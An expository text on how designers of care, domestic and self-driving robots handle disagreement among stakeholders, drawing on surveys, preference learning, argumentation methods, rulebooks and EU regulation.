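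Teams can also choose defaults that do less harm when the rules are wrong or incomplete. For example, they can have the robot make an emergency call unless it has clear evidence that the person refuses. In an unforeseen situation, this default will usually lead to an unnecessary call. That is much safer than requiring clear evidence of assent before calling, which may leave someone on the floor.

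A team still has to decide when to stop adding exceptions. Townsend and colleagues suggest stopping when further work would not increase anyone's confidence in the rule. This is vague, and it depends on whose confidence counts, since engineers may feel sure about a rule that a resident could fault immediately. Calinescu and colleagues list formal stopping criteria among the unsolved problems. They also consider cancelling the robot a good outcome if a team cannot find a stable combination of rules and capabilities, because this keeps a robot that could violate people's norms out of their homes.

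## When stakeholders want different things from the same robot

Even when a rule conflicts with no other rule, people can disagree about the number in it. Suppose a care home agrees that its robot should tell a resident's family about a missed dose of medicine, but not how long the robot should wait first. The designers ask 100 residents. Sixty say about 3 hours, and the other 40 say about 9, so that they have time to deal with the missed dose themselves. The average is 5.4 hours, which hardly anyone asked for.

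### Two peaks and a misleading average

The residents' answers form a multimodal norm distribution, a spread of opinion about proper behaviour that has two or more separate peaks. Designers can write it as a weighted mixture of groups:

*p*(*x*) = *w*₁*N*(*x*; *m*₁, *s*₁) + *w*₂*N*(*x*; *m*₂, *s*₂)

Here *x* is the waiting time and *p*(*x*) is how common that answer is. Each *N* is a bell curve for one group, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and each weight *w* is that group's share of the residents. About 68% of a group lies within one standard deviation of its mean. In the example the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the means are 3 and 9 hours, and both standard deviations are 1 hour.

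Two groups of equal size and spread produce two peaks only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart. A bell curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards beyond that, so the combined curve dips at the halfway point only if that point is more than one standard deviation from both means. Groups of unequal size have to be somewhat further apart. The residents' groups are six standard deviations apart, so their peaks are easy to see.

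The table counts the residents who would get a waiting time within an hour of the one they want.

| Waiting time | Residents within an hour of their wish |
|---|---|
| 5.4 hours (the average) | 5 |
| 4 hours (the median) | 29 |
| 3 hours | 41 |
| 9 hours | 27 |
| A choice of 3 or 9 hours | 68 |

A designer who saw only the mean of the 100 answers (5.4 hours) and their standard deviation (3.1 hours) could miss all this. A single bell curve with those figures would put about 25 residents within an hour of the mean, five times the real number. Plotting the answers before summarising them avoids this mistake.

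### Votes with reasons

People can also disagree about real robots, and a single design detail can change how divided they are. Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos (2011), in *Survey-Based Discussions on Morally Contentious Applications of Interactive Robotics*, surveyed about 300 people online with a tool called N-Reasons. Respondents answered Yes, No or Neutral and had to give a reason, either by writing their own or by voting for one that an earlier respondent had written.

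As each survey went on, more people voted for existing reasons and fewer wrote new ones, until the list settled. Moon and colleagues call this saturation and take it as a sign that respondents found the list sufficient, though not necessarily complete. Some respondents may simply have found it easier to vote than to write.

| Question | Yes | No | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should remote-controlled Predator aircraft carry lethal weapons in combat? | 35% | 53% | 12% |
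| Should anyone develop fully autonomous, lethally armed Predators? | 9% | 81% | 10% |
| Should robots take over part of older people's physical care from human carers? (The example was a bathing robot.) | 66% | 7% | 26% |

Respondents split over the remote-controlled aircraft, with few in the middle, but most rejected the autonomous version. Among those who accepted the remote-controlled aircraft, the most common reason (31%) was that a human operator still made the key decisions. That reason does not apply to a fully autonomous aircraft, which helps explain why most respondents rejected it.

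The reasons also show which objections a designer could address. A third of those who opposed arming the remote-controlled aircraft feared that distant operators would not feel the consequences of their actions. Better training or a different control room might reassure some of them. Another 22% thought killing was wrong, and no change to the aircraft would satisfy them.

The neutral answers about the bathing robot are the most useful to an engineer. Of the respondents who gave them, 23% wanted the robot to assist human carers without replacing them, and 20% thought its use should be optional. Both views could become requirements, but a team that counted only Yes and No votes would have missed them.

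Vote counts without reasons can also mislead. When researchers used N-Reasons to ask about a driverless train that would kill five people unless it turned and killed one, only 37% said it should turn. Many of the most popular reasons assumed that the train could stop, which was not one of the options. People who gave those reasons had rejected the choice instead of weighing it, so the low figure may not reflect a moral objection to sacrificing one person.

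The percentages do not represent the wider public, because Moon and colleagues recruited respondents through blogs, mailing lists and Facebook groups, and later respondents could see earlier respondents' reasons before answering. The survey also does not show what people who need help with bathing would want.

### Differences between and within countries

A company that sells one robot in several countries might expect opinions to differ by country. For *Perceptions of domestic robots' normative behavior across cultures*, Li, Milani and colleagues (2019) asked 301 people in the United States and 435 in China about 15 household situations. Participants rated each possible action separately, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives the mean ratings for some of the actions, with standard deviations in brackets.

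| Situation | What the robot does | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dinner guest may be allergic to the food | Nothing, out of table manners | 1.66 (0.98) | 4.21 (1.87) |
| | Interrupts and tells everyone | 4.49 (2.03) | 3.56 (1.75) |
| There is an emergency while the owner is in the bathroom | Enters at once | 5.35 (1.86) | 4.56 (1.96) |
| | Knocks first | 4.32 (2.00) | 4.79 (1.77) |
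| Someone asks the robot to judge an outfit | Answers honestly | 5.40 (1.60) | 4.69 (1.53) |
| | Answers tactfully | 3.94 (2.00) | 5.14 (1.57) |

Participants' country accounted for 39% of the variation in ratings for doing nothing about the allergy, but only about 4% for entering the bathroom. Whether the emergency was a fire or a burst pipe accounted for about 10%. Most of the disagreement about the bathroom was between people in the same country.

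Some of the ratings may have clustered around two opposing values, but the published figures are not enough to tell. American ratings for knocking first had a mean of 4.32 and a standard deviation of 2.00. A mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 would result if people chose all seven ratings equally often, but also if half chose 2 and half chose 6. A compromise might be tolerable to many people in the first case, but would probably please very few in the second.

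The differences between countries may also have causes other than culture. The Chinese participants were about ten years younger on average, and 64% of them were women, compared with about half of the Americans. Li and colleagues suggest that the allergy ratings differ so much because food allergies are less common in Asia and people there take them less seriously. If so, the two groups disagree partly about how dangerous the food is, and information about allergies might bring their ratings closer together.

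Participants in both countries gave their highest ratings to a third response to the allergy, in which the robot quietly tells the owner. But all of them had been told to imagine being the host. The guest, who could be seriously ill within minutes, might want the robot to speak up.

### Checking that a disagreement is real

Suppose a second care home asks its residents to choose between an early and a late message to the family, and they split evenly. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that very different situations could produce this result. The residents may belong to two settled camps. They may all answer differently from one day to the next. Or they may have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer. If the answers are anonymous and the form offers only the two options, a team cannot tell these situations apart, however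 many residents it asks.

The team can find out by asking some residents the same question twice and letting people decline to choose. Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement as

*τ* = 2(*D*different − *D*same)

where *D*different is how often two different people disagree and *D*same is how often one person gives different answers on two occasions. If pairs of residents disagree 50% of the time but individuals change their own answers only 10% of the time, *τ* is 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8. The maximum is 1, so most of this disagreement is lasting. If residents contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, *τ* is 0. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a survey of methods for learning collective decisions, published in 2026, describes a similar argument for offering people a third answer.

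According to Saravanan and colleagues, the team should ask more questions if many people decline to choose. If few decline, it should personalise the robot's behaviour when *τ* is high and can average the answers when *τ* is low. They tested this only on simulated data, and their formula assumes that the second answer does not depend on the first. A resident who repeats her first answer to seem consistent would look more certain than she is. A team could reduce this problem by waiting a few weeks before asking again and wording the question differently.

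### Learning several sets of preferences

Some robots learn from people's preferences instead of following written rules. Engineers show people several movements the robot could make, ask which they prefer, and use the answers to fit a reward function, a formula that scores each movement. The robot then chooses movements with high scores. If people want different things, a single reward function may suit none of them.

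Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) studied conflicting preferences in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, using a robot that puts a banana on one of three shelves. People can reasonably prefer any of the three. The middle shelf is for fruit but is so full that other fruit may fall off. The top shelf has some room but holds cooked meals, and the bottom shelf has plenty of room but usually holds toys.

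The method assumes a fixed number of groups, each with its own reward function *R* and its own share of the answers. A person ranks several movements by picking the best, then the best of those left, and so on. The probability of picking movement *i* is

exp(*R*(*i*)) / [exp(*R*(1)) + exp(*R*(2)) + …]

where the sum covers all the movements still available. A higher score therefore makes a movement more likely to come first without guaranteeing it. The software estimates the groups' reward functions and shares from all the rankings together, and does not need to know who gave which ranking.

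Rankings are necessary because comparing two options at a time can hide the groups. Suppose half of a household ranks the shelves top, middle, bottom, and the other half ranks them bottom, middle, top. Every comparison between two shelves then splits evenly, as it would if everyone ranked the shelves at random. The full rankings reveal the difference, because nobody in the divided household ranks the middle shelf first, whereas people ranking at random would do so a third of the time.

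With *K* movements in each ranking, the method can separate up to ⌊(*K* − 2)/2⌋! groups, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ! means factorial. For example, six movements are enough for two groups, and eight for six groups. This guarantee assumes unlimited data and people who choose according to the method's formula for choices.

In simulations with 100 pairs of people, the two-group model became more accurate as it received more rankings, while the one-group model's typical error hardly changed. Myers and colleagues then asked 26 people, in pairs, to rank videos of a real robot. The software needed about 10% fewer rankings when it chose the most informative questions than when it chose them at random. The study with people mainly compared ways of choosing questions, so it does not show whether anyone was happier with the robot's behavior.

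Engineers using this method have to choose the number of groups in advance, although they can try several numbers and compare the results. A person may also belong to more than one group. Myers and colleagues give the example of a driver who is usually timid but drives more aggressively when in a hurry.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), which concerns AI models trained on people's judgements, proves that when engineers ignore the groups and pool everyone's comparisons, a standard learning method ranks options by their Borda count. An option gains a point each time someone prefers it to another option. Suppose the care home offers waiting times of 3, 6 and 9 hours. The 60 residents who want early messages rank them 3, 6, 9, and the other 40 rank them 9, 6, 3. This gives 3 hours 120 points, 6 hours 100 and 9 hours 80. The method would choose 3 hours, but it would rate 6 hours above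 9 even though 6 hours is nobody's first choice.

A Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. The points would be the same even if the 60 had only a mild preference and an early message would make the 40 very upset. A team that cares about intensity has to ask about it separately. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes a related limit, which is that engineers cannot learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons when people's preferences differ.

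*PrefMoE* (2026) fits several reward functions to conflicting judgements from large crowds, then combines them with weights that vary by movement. This may describe the data better, but the weights don't depend on whom the robot is serving. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lets people name their own criteria, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene, and compare movements on each one. Two people may then find that they agree about which movement is faster and disagree only about whether speed matters, which is much easier to discuss than two opposite rankings.

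### Choosing a response

Even a perfect model of the residents' wishes would not determine how long the robot should wait. Leaving aside who has the authority to decide, a team has five main options.

| Response | What the robot does about a missed dose | Suitable when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | Tells every family after 3 hours | Everyone has to share one behaviour and the minority loses little | The same 40 residents lose every time |
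| A minimum acceptable to all | Waits for a time that everyone can tolerate | People's limits overlap | There may be no such time, or it may help nobody much |
| Separate modes | Waits 3 or 9 hours, as the resident has chosen | The choice mainly affects the person who makes it | Residents who never choose get the default |
| Asking | Asks the resident each time whether to tell the family | There is time to ask and the person can answer | People stop paying attention to frequent questions |
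| Not building the feature | Never contacts families | People object to the feature itself | Residents who wanted it go without |

To find an acceptable minimum, the designers should ask each resident for the earliest and latest acceptable waiting times as well as the ideal. They know only the ideal times so far, not how far from them the robot could go before a resident objected. If everyone could tolerate a difference of up to four hours, the average wait of 5.4 hours would be acceptable to about 83 residents, and the majority's choice of 3 hours to only about 61. Although the average looked hopeless before, it would then be the better compromise.

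Separate modes seem most suitable in the missed-dose example because one resident's choice barely affects the others. The robot could even let each resident set an exact time, with 3 and 9 hours as suggestions. Individual settings don't work when people with different wishes share a space, as when a delivery robot tries to enter an occupied elevator. Residents also have to choose a mode, which some with dementia may not be able to do. The team therefore still has to decide on a default, which will always apply to those residents.

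Asking is harder when two people give the robot opposing instructions. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, consider a robot that tests older adults for frailty. A caregiver wants the resident to repeat a physical test, and the resident refuses because it feels unsafe. The robot treats each person's reasons, and its own observations, as arguments that support or attack the options. Each argument and option starts with a score from 0 to 1. The robot subtracts the strength of an option's attackers from that of its supporters to get *E*, and then adjusts the option's initial score *b*:

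strength = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *E*²/(1 + *E*²) if *E* is positive

strength = *b* − *b* × *E*²/(1 + *E*²) otherwise

Suppose both options start at 0.5, the caregiver's argument for repeating the test has a strength of 0.6, and the resident's argument for stopping has a strength of 0.8. *E* is then −0.2 for repeating, which gives a result of 0.48, and +0.2 for stopping, which gives 0.52, so the robot narrowly decides to stop. If it also detects a risk of falling, with a strength of 0.7, the results become 0.28 for repeating and 0.72 for stopping. If the options tie, the robot can ask both people for more reasons and recalculate.

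An engineer can show the caregiver exactly why the robot stopped, which would be difficult with a learned reward function. But the outcome depends on scores that somebody has to set. If there were no risk of falling, raising the caregiver's score from 0.6 to 0.9 would make the robot repeat the test. A resident who struggles to express her reasons could also lose to a caregiver who gives several. A refusal to undergo a physical test should normally settle the matter, so the robot should not weigh it against other arguments. Civit and colleagues illustrate the method with an example and did not test it with caregivers and residents. The method seems better suited to disagreements about speed or timing, where neither person has a right to the final word.

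Sometimes the only way to address an objection is not to build the feature. No choice of modes would satisfy the N-Reasons respondents who thought it was wrong to develop autonomous weapons, and a civilian under the aircraft could not opt out. Dropping the missed-dose feature would be excessive if residents could switch it off, but it would make more sense if they feared that their families would pressure them to leave it on.

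### Norms that a robot should not follow

Most of these responses aim to give people what they say they want. A survey can show which norms are common, but a common norm can still be unjust. White Americans once generally supported racial segregation, and a robot that followed the majority's norms then would have helped enforce it. In *What's appropriate?!*, an essay about robots in public spaces, Lena Fiedler argues that designers should not build robots to follow oppressive norms just because most people accept them.

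People can also follow a norm that many of them privately dislike. In the 1990s, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that many college students privately disliked heavy drinking but joined in because they thought their friends approved. Heavy drinking would count as a norm under the definition Malle and colleagues use, because students followed the practice and appeared to expect it of each other. Care-home residents might similarly tell designers that families should know about every missed dose because they assume everyone else thinks so. A robot that then told the families would make the norm seem widely supported and harder to object to.

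Changing norms are another difficulty. People in Europe largely stopped shaking hands within weeks of the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and a greeting robot with fixed rules would have kept offering its hand. A robot that learns from people's behaviour could adapt, but it cannot easily distinguish a breach of a norm from the start of a new one. It therefore risks copying rudeness if it adapts too quickly, or helping to preserve an outdated norm if it adapts too slowly.

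Asking experts to choose the norms does not solve the problem, because they may impose their own standards on everyone else. For example, a company might program a robot to ignore any command that contains a swear word. Many people dislike swearing, but adults are entitled to swear in their own homes.

Robots should still take norms into account, because people rely on them to predict what others will do. A hospital robot that disregarded queues and closed doors would be a nuisance or a danger. But common practice alone is not enough to justify a robot's behavior. Designers can use it as evidence of what people expect, then check it against the law and the interests of those it disadvantages. They can also ask residents privately what they want and what they think other residents want. If the two sets of answers differ, the apparent norm may have little support.

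Fiedler discusses two ways to put justice ahead of custom. Brey and Dainow build six values into the design process: human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency and accountability. Zhu and colleagues draw on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and ask whether a robot expands what people are able to do and be, such as being healthy or playing. Fiedler acknowledges that both approaches remain largely conceptual. They give designers grounds to reject segregation but help less with the missed dose, where the early message supports well-being and the late one supports agency and privacy.

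### Guessing which group someone belongs to

Once a team has found two groups, having the robot guess which one a person belongs to can easily become stereotyping, even though it would spare people the questions. Fiedler imagines a robot in a Berlin park that addresses elderly women in German but assumes that a person of colour speaks English. Its designers may have meant to be helpful, but the robot would be treating some residents of the city as foreigners because of their skin colour.

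A robot that behaves the same way towards everyone can also be unfair. A reception robot whose designers consider it polite to uncover one's face might ask all visitors to do so, and offend a woman who wears a veil for religious reasons. Fiedler points out that even participatory design can produce fixed rules that reflect one group's norms and exclude others.

Guessing an owner's preference from their nationality is often inaccurate as well as insulting. In the bathroom emergency, Americans were more likely than Chinese participants to want the robot to enter at once. But if the ratings in each country were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen Chinese participant would favour entering more strongly than a randomly chosen American would about 39% of the time. Asking the owner during setup whether the robot should knock would take a few seconds and give a far better answer.

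A robot that meets strangers can let them choose, since it can't ask everyone in advance. For example, it could show a greeting in several languages and continue in the one the person selects. On the street it might have to use a screen, because according to Fiedler, traffic rules generally prohibit robots from speaking there without a special permit. The robot can also respond to what people do without guessing who they are, such as by slowing down for anyone who walks slowly, whether or not they look old.

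### Keeping norms and values aligned

Residents move in and out, and those who stay may change their minds, so even a good decision about the missed dose may not last. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes a community and its technology as in value-norm equilibrium when the members' values align with the norms that govern them. When values and norms are not aligned, people have to choose between following a norm and acting on their values.

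Ajmeri and colleagues propose two ways to restore the balance. In norm revision, the organisation changes the norm. In value reflection, individuals reconsider their priorities or become aware of priorities they had not noticed. If the care home tells all families about a missed dose after 3 hours, some residents may start hiding them from the robot. A pattern of hidden doses, rather than a single one, would be a reason to revise the norm and offer a longer wait. A resident who had wanted a 9-hour wait might reconsider her priorities after a missed dose made her ill.

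The paper is a research agenda, and its central measurements do not exist yet. It proposes developing indices of misalignment for individuals, groups and whole systems, including some that account for minority values, and finding the point at which misalignment is serious enough to justify a change. Norms become irrelevant if they change too slowly, but changing them too quickly makes it hard for people to coordinate. A care home could start more simply by reviewing the rule every few months and recording who has asked for an exception.

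An equilibrium can also be unfair. A community whose members all approve of discrimination has aligned values and norms. An organisation could also reach equilibrium by persuading people to want what its robot already does, which would be much cheaper than changing the robot. Ajmeri and colleagues recognise part of this danger, saying that disobedience can be desirable and that value reflection should not undermine autonomy or pluralism. In the care home, a fall in complaints about the 3-hour rule could mean that residents have come to agree with it or that they have given up objecting, so the staff would have to ask them which it was.

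## Which decisions belong to the law, the organisation, the designers and the user

The residents of a care home can reasonably decide among themselves how long a robot waits before it reports a missed dose. Even if they all agree, they can't decide how hard its arm may press against a visitor, because the visitor would bear the injury and had no say. A team therefore has to work out which forum should make each decision, such as a legislature, a care home, a design team or one resident.

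### Why no single forum can settle everything

Suppose a large care home picks 12 residents at random for a workshop about its robot. If 10% of its residents are deaf, the chance that no deaf person attends is 28% (0.9¹²). For a group that makes up 5% of residents, the chance that none of them attends is 54%. The home could fix this by choosing participants more carefully, but the workshop would still leave out cleaners, visiting grandchildren, paramedics and whoever moves in next year.

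*Responsible Service Robots* (Van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues, 2025) describes three workshops on robots for public services in Brussels, one of them titled "Citizen Needs in the Smart City". Half of the 40 participants were civil servants, 35% came from industry and 15% from academia. They worried that robots would take the jobs of low-skilled and older workers, but the breakdown of participants has no category for those workers. The workshops also had no authority to allow robots on public roads. Belgian traffic law originally required every moving vehicle to have a driver, and since 2018 the minister responsible for road traffic has been able to grant temporary exemptions for trials.

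Legislatures have authority that workshops lack, but they know much less about any particular place. ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots, covers snow, slopes and uneven ground, but Van der Schoor and colleagues point out that it does not cover crowds, unspoken social norms or people who misbehave around a robot. Crowds and vandalism came up several times in the Brussels workshops. Participants who saw prototypes also found quick movements unpredictable and distrusted them. A standards committee could require robots to "move predictably", but somebody would still have to find out what speed is too fast in a particular corridor.

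Law and standards also take a long time. According to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the European Commission asked two standards bodies in May 2023 to write standards for high-risk AI systems. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

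### Five levels

| Level | Who decides | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and standards | Legislatures, regulators and standards bodies | They can bind every manufacturer and protect people who never meet one | They are slow and have to write in general terms |
| Sector or organisation | Care regulators, professional bodies, or the company or care home that runs the robot | They can make practice consistent and answer for it | They may put their own costs or liability first |
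| Local community | The people who share a space, such as residents, staff and regular visitors | They know its routines and norms | A majority can ignore a minority |
| Design team | Engineers and designers | They know what the robot can detect and do | They may not notice their own assumptions |
| Individual user | The person whom the robot serves | They know what they want | Their choice may affect other people |

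Calinescu and colleagues list the outside sources of norms for their home-care robot, ALMI, in a similar order. Global principles from UNESCO and the OECD come first, followed by international standards, EU law, and British bodies such as the Care Quality Commission. The researchers also expect teams that apply these frameworks to a real robot to find gaps, which the responsible bodies can then fix.

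### Reasons for choosing a level

The more a decision's risks fall on people who gain nothing from the robot, the stronger the case for making it at a level that represents them. A resident who asks for fewer reminders about lunch risks only missing her own lunch, while a company that decides how its delivery robot crosses a cycle path also decides how much risk cyclists face.

Some choices affect other people without endangering anyone. *A/IS culture and context*, which reproduces guidance from the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, says that a user can decide how often a care robot checks on them or how it arranges their kitchen, but can't have it use derogatory language about a social group, because that violates the norms of the wider community.

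Other decisions need to be the same for everyone. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) compares traffic rules in Britain and the United States, where cars drive on opposite sides of the road and only American drivers may turn at a red light. Neither side is better, but a manufacturer can't let each customer choose. Uniformity matters less for robots that stay in one person's home, though nurses who visit ten homes a day would still want the emergency stop in the same place on every robot.

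Decisions that are easy to reverse can also go to a lower level, because people can learn from their mistakes. A resident who turns a robot's voice down too far can turn it up again. Irreversible decisions need more scrutiny beforehand, since nobody can retrieve a video that has spread online, and an older person may never recover fully from a broken hip.

Some decisions require expertise, but experts should not automatically have the final say. An engineer can calculate how far a robot travels before it stops, but cannot determine from that alone how much longer residents should wait for their medicine so that the robot can go more slowly.

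These considerations can conflict. If a resident refuses insulin, the risk is mainly hers, which is a reason to let her decide. But the harm may be permanent, and judging it takes medical knowledge. One solution is for professional bodies to specify how staff check that she understands the danger and whom the robot notifies, while she decides what goes into her body.

### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

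Dividing decisions between levels is useful only if the lower levels can't reverse higher-level decisions unnoticed. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) offer a mathematical way to prevent this, which they developed for the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy.

A rulebook is a set of rules with a ranking. Each rule is a function *r* that gives every possible outcome *x* a number *r*(*x*), where 0 means full compliance and higher numbers mean worse violations. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, *r*(*x*) could be the time the car spends above the limit. This works better than scoring every breach as 1, because a car that has to exceed the limit can still keep its score lower by slowing down again. For collisions with people, *r*(*x*) could be the kinetic energy the car transfers to their bodies.

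The ranking is a preorder, so two rules can have equal rank or no order relative to each other. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less than *y* does.

In one example, a car approaches an obstacle and has four possible paths.

| Path | Obstacle blocks it | Crosses the lane boundary | Comes too close to the obstacle | Length |
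|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: stay behind the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| *b*: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| *c*: cross the boundary and pass | No | Yes | No | Third shortest |
| *d*: cross the boundary and pass by a longer path | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Suppose a regulator ranks getting past the obstacle highest and path length lowest, and does not rank lane keeping against clearance. Under this ranking, all the other paths are better than *a*, and *c* is better than *d* because it is shorter. The ranking puts neither *b* nor *c* above the other, so a manufacturer can choose between them. The car takes *c* if the manufacturer ranks clearance above lane keeping, and *b* if it ranks lane keeping above clearance. Censi and colleagues ran the planning software for a Renault Zoe test car with both rankings, and the car's path changed accordingly.

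The lower level may change a rulebook in three ways. It can rank two rules that had no order, merge rules of equal rank into one (for example, by taking a weighted sum), or add a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that these changes preserve every strict preference between outcomes the rulebook already implied. If the regulator's rulebook ranks outcome *c* above outcome *a*, a manufacturer that makes only these changes can't end up with one that ranks *a* above *c*.

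An international body could therefore write a base rulebook, and countries and then manufacturers could add to it. But a country could only add a new rule below all the existing ones. The international body would have to leave out minor matters such as passenger comfort, because a country's new traffic law would otherwise rank below them.

### Who should rank the rules

Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulation, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public discussion. In their view, manufacturers can treat the remaining choices as implementation details.

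One of their experiments supports this. Two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres in front of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, one in each lane. The car can brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 9.5² / (2 × 3.5) ≈ 12.9 metres to stop and will hit one of them. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to slow down. If the rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding those that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle coming the wrong way.

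The second ranking leads to a faster collision, but a reasonable person could defend it because it spares a driver who has done nothing wrong. It also reduces the manufacturer's liability, and a company should not be the one to decide how much extra impact speed is acceptable in exchange for that.

The proof covers the ranking of the rules but not how each rule measures a violation. Even if a regulator ranked clearance near the top, a manufacturer could set the required distance so low that its cars almost never broke the rule. Censi and colleagues suggest that cars could learn this distance from data to suit the local driving culture. Regulators who care about a rule therefore need to specify how violations are measured as well as where the rule ranks.

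Ranking also gets harder as the number of rules grows. The company used about 15 rules for driving in a limited area, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. Some rules rarely apply, such as the one against scaring farm animals. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a later version by Xiao and colleagues that makes every rule comparable with every other. This gives the car clearer instructions but leaves no unranked pairs for lower levels to settle.

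A single ranking may not suit every situation either. *ScenicRules* (2026) lets the priorities of whole groups of rules change, so that an ambulance on duty can put progress above road rules and briefly drive against traffic. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) reports that experts in interviews treated obeying traffic law as conditional, often letting safety or even traffic flow override it. The paper presents this as a problem for fixed hierarchies.

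It is also a reason to involve people other than experts as well, since pedestrians may not agree that traffic flow justifies breaking the law. If the ranking changes by situation, someone also has to decide when each ranking applies. For the ambulance, a legislature or regulator has to define which vehicles qualify and when they are on duty.

### The Jiminy Advisor

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes the Jiminy Advisor, a system that compares stakeholders' reasons when a dispute comes up, whereas a rulebook settles priorities in advance. Each stakeholder has a software "avatar" that holds its norms, because no manufacturer or regulator can have a person on call for every machine.

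One example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. The system can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police.

| Source | Argument | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | The home should tell the parents, and then it should not tell the police | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
| Manufacturer | The home should not report customers to the police unless the law requires it | Good to consumers, privacy |
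| Law | A minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, so the home should tell the police | Health, legality |
| Teenager | Smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal | None |
| The home's sensors | The smoking is recreational | None |

One argument attacks another if their conclusions are incompatible or if it undermines the other's reasoning. The software looks for sets in which no argument attacks another, every attack from outside is countered, and no further argument can be added. The sensors' observation defeats the teenager's argument. This leaves two possible sets. Both contain the observation, one along with the law's argument and the other along with the parents' and the manufacturer's arguments.

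To choose between them, the software needs a ranking of values. In the example, the ranking from highest to lowest is legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, and health. Liao and colleagues compare the sets in two ways. Their "democratic" principle favours the set whose highest value ranks higher. The law's set contains legality, so it wins and the home calls the police. Their "elitist" principle favours the set whose lowest value ranks higher. Both sets contain health, so they tie.

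With a complete order like this one, the democratic principle compares only the highest value on each side, and the elitist principle only the lowest. The names do not refer to voting. Legality prevails over the five values that the parents and the manufacturer contribute between them. If responsibility ranked above legality, the police would not be involved under the same method, so whoever ranks the values has most of the power.

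Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to supply this order when they approve a product. For non-critical systems, they would let the user set it. They leave open how to justify the order and how to treat stakeholders fairly. For instance, a stakeholder who writes their norms after reading everyone else's has an advantage.

The avatars must also represent their stakeholders' norms accurately. The example assumes that the law calls for the police to be told about any illegal behaviour, but a real legal system may let the householder decide whether to report it. Liao and colleagues say that manufacturers and users would have to write down the norms they want their avatars to represent, and that nobody has yet worked out what form such a document should take. A friend who was smoking with the teenager would have no avatar.

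The later version of Jiminy relies less on ranking. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), it first considers how the arguments relate, then combines the stakeholders' norms, and ranks the stakeholders only if both steps fail. In the smart home, combining the norms would probably put the manufacturer on the law's side, because the manufacturer's own argument makes an exception for legal duties. The parents would still disagree with the law, so Jiminy would have to rank the stakeholders.

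### Hard and soft ethics

A simpler approach is to separate what people may negotiate from what they may not. Silva Junior and colleagues do this using the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics imposes constraints such as safety and certification, which stay the same however a system adapts. Soft ethics covers values such as autonomy, privacy and fairness, which people can interpret in context and trade off within limits.

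Separating hard constraints from negotiable requirements helps determine who should make each decision. If law and standards fix the hard constraints, workshop participants can negotiate everything else without the risk of bargaining away the emergency stop. Organisers can also tell them honestly what they can change.

Sorting whole values in this way can go wrong. It did with the body sensor network, where three engineers removed a limit on outdoor tracking. They negotiated the consent goal as if it were soft, although it rested partly on data-protection regulations. They treated the need to keep the sensors running as hard, but that need came from the system's design.

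It would be safer to sort requirements individually. The law fixes some privacy requirements, such as when a company needs someone's consent, while people can negotiate others, such as whether a light or a sound shows that a robot is recording. Someone outside the engineering team, such as a lawyer or a patients' representative, should check the sorting, because engineers tend to see an expensive change to their own system as impossible.

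### What EU law fixes as of December 2026

Three EU laws are especially important for a care robot. The GDPR governs the personal data it collects. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will govern the safety of the machine.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the relationship between the last two when it came into force in July 2026. It postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and exempted machinery from their direct application.

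| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Since 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's bans on certain practices (the Omnibus added further bans from 2 December 2026) |
| Since 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest of the AI Act, but not its requirements for high-risk systems |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's requirements for the high-risk uses in its Annex III, which include emotion recognition |
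| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, and equivalent requirements under the Machinery Regulation |

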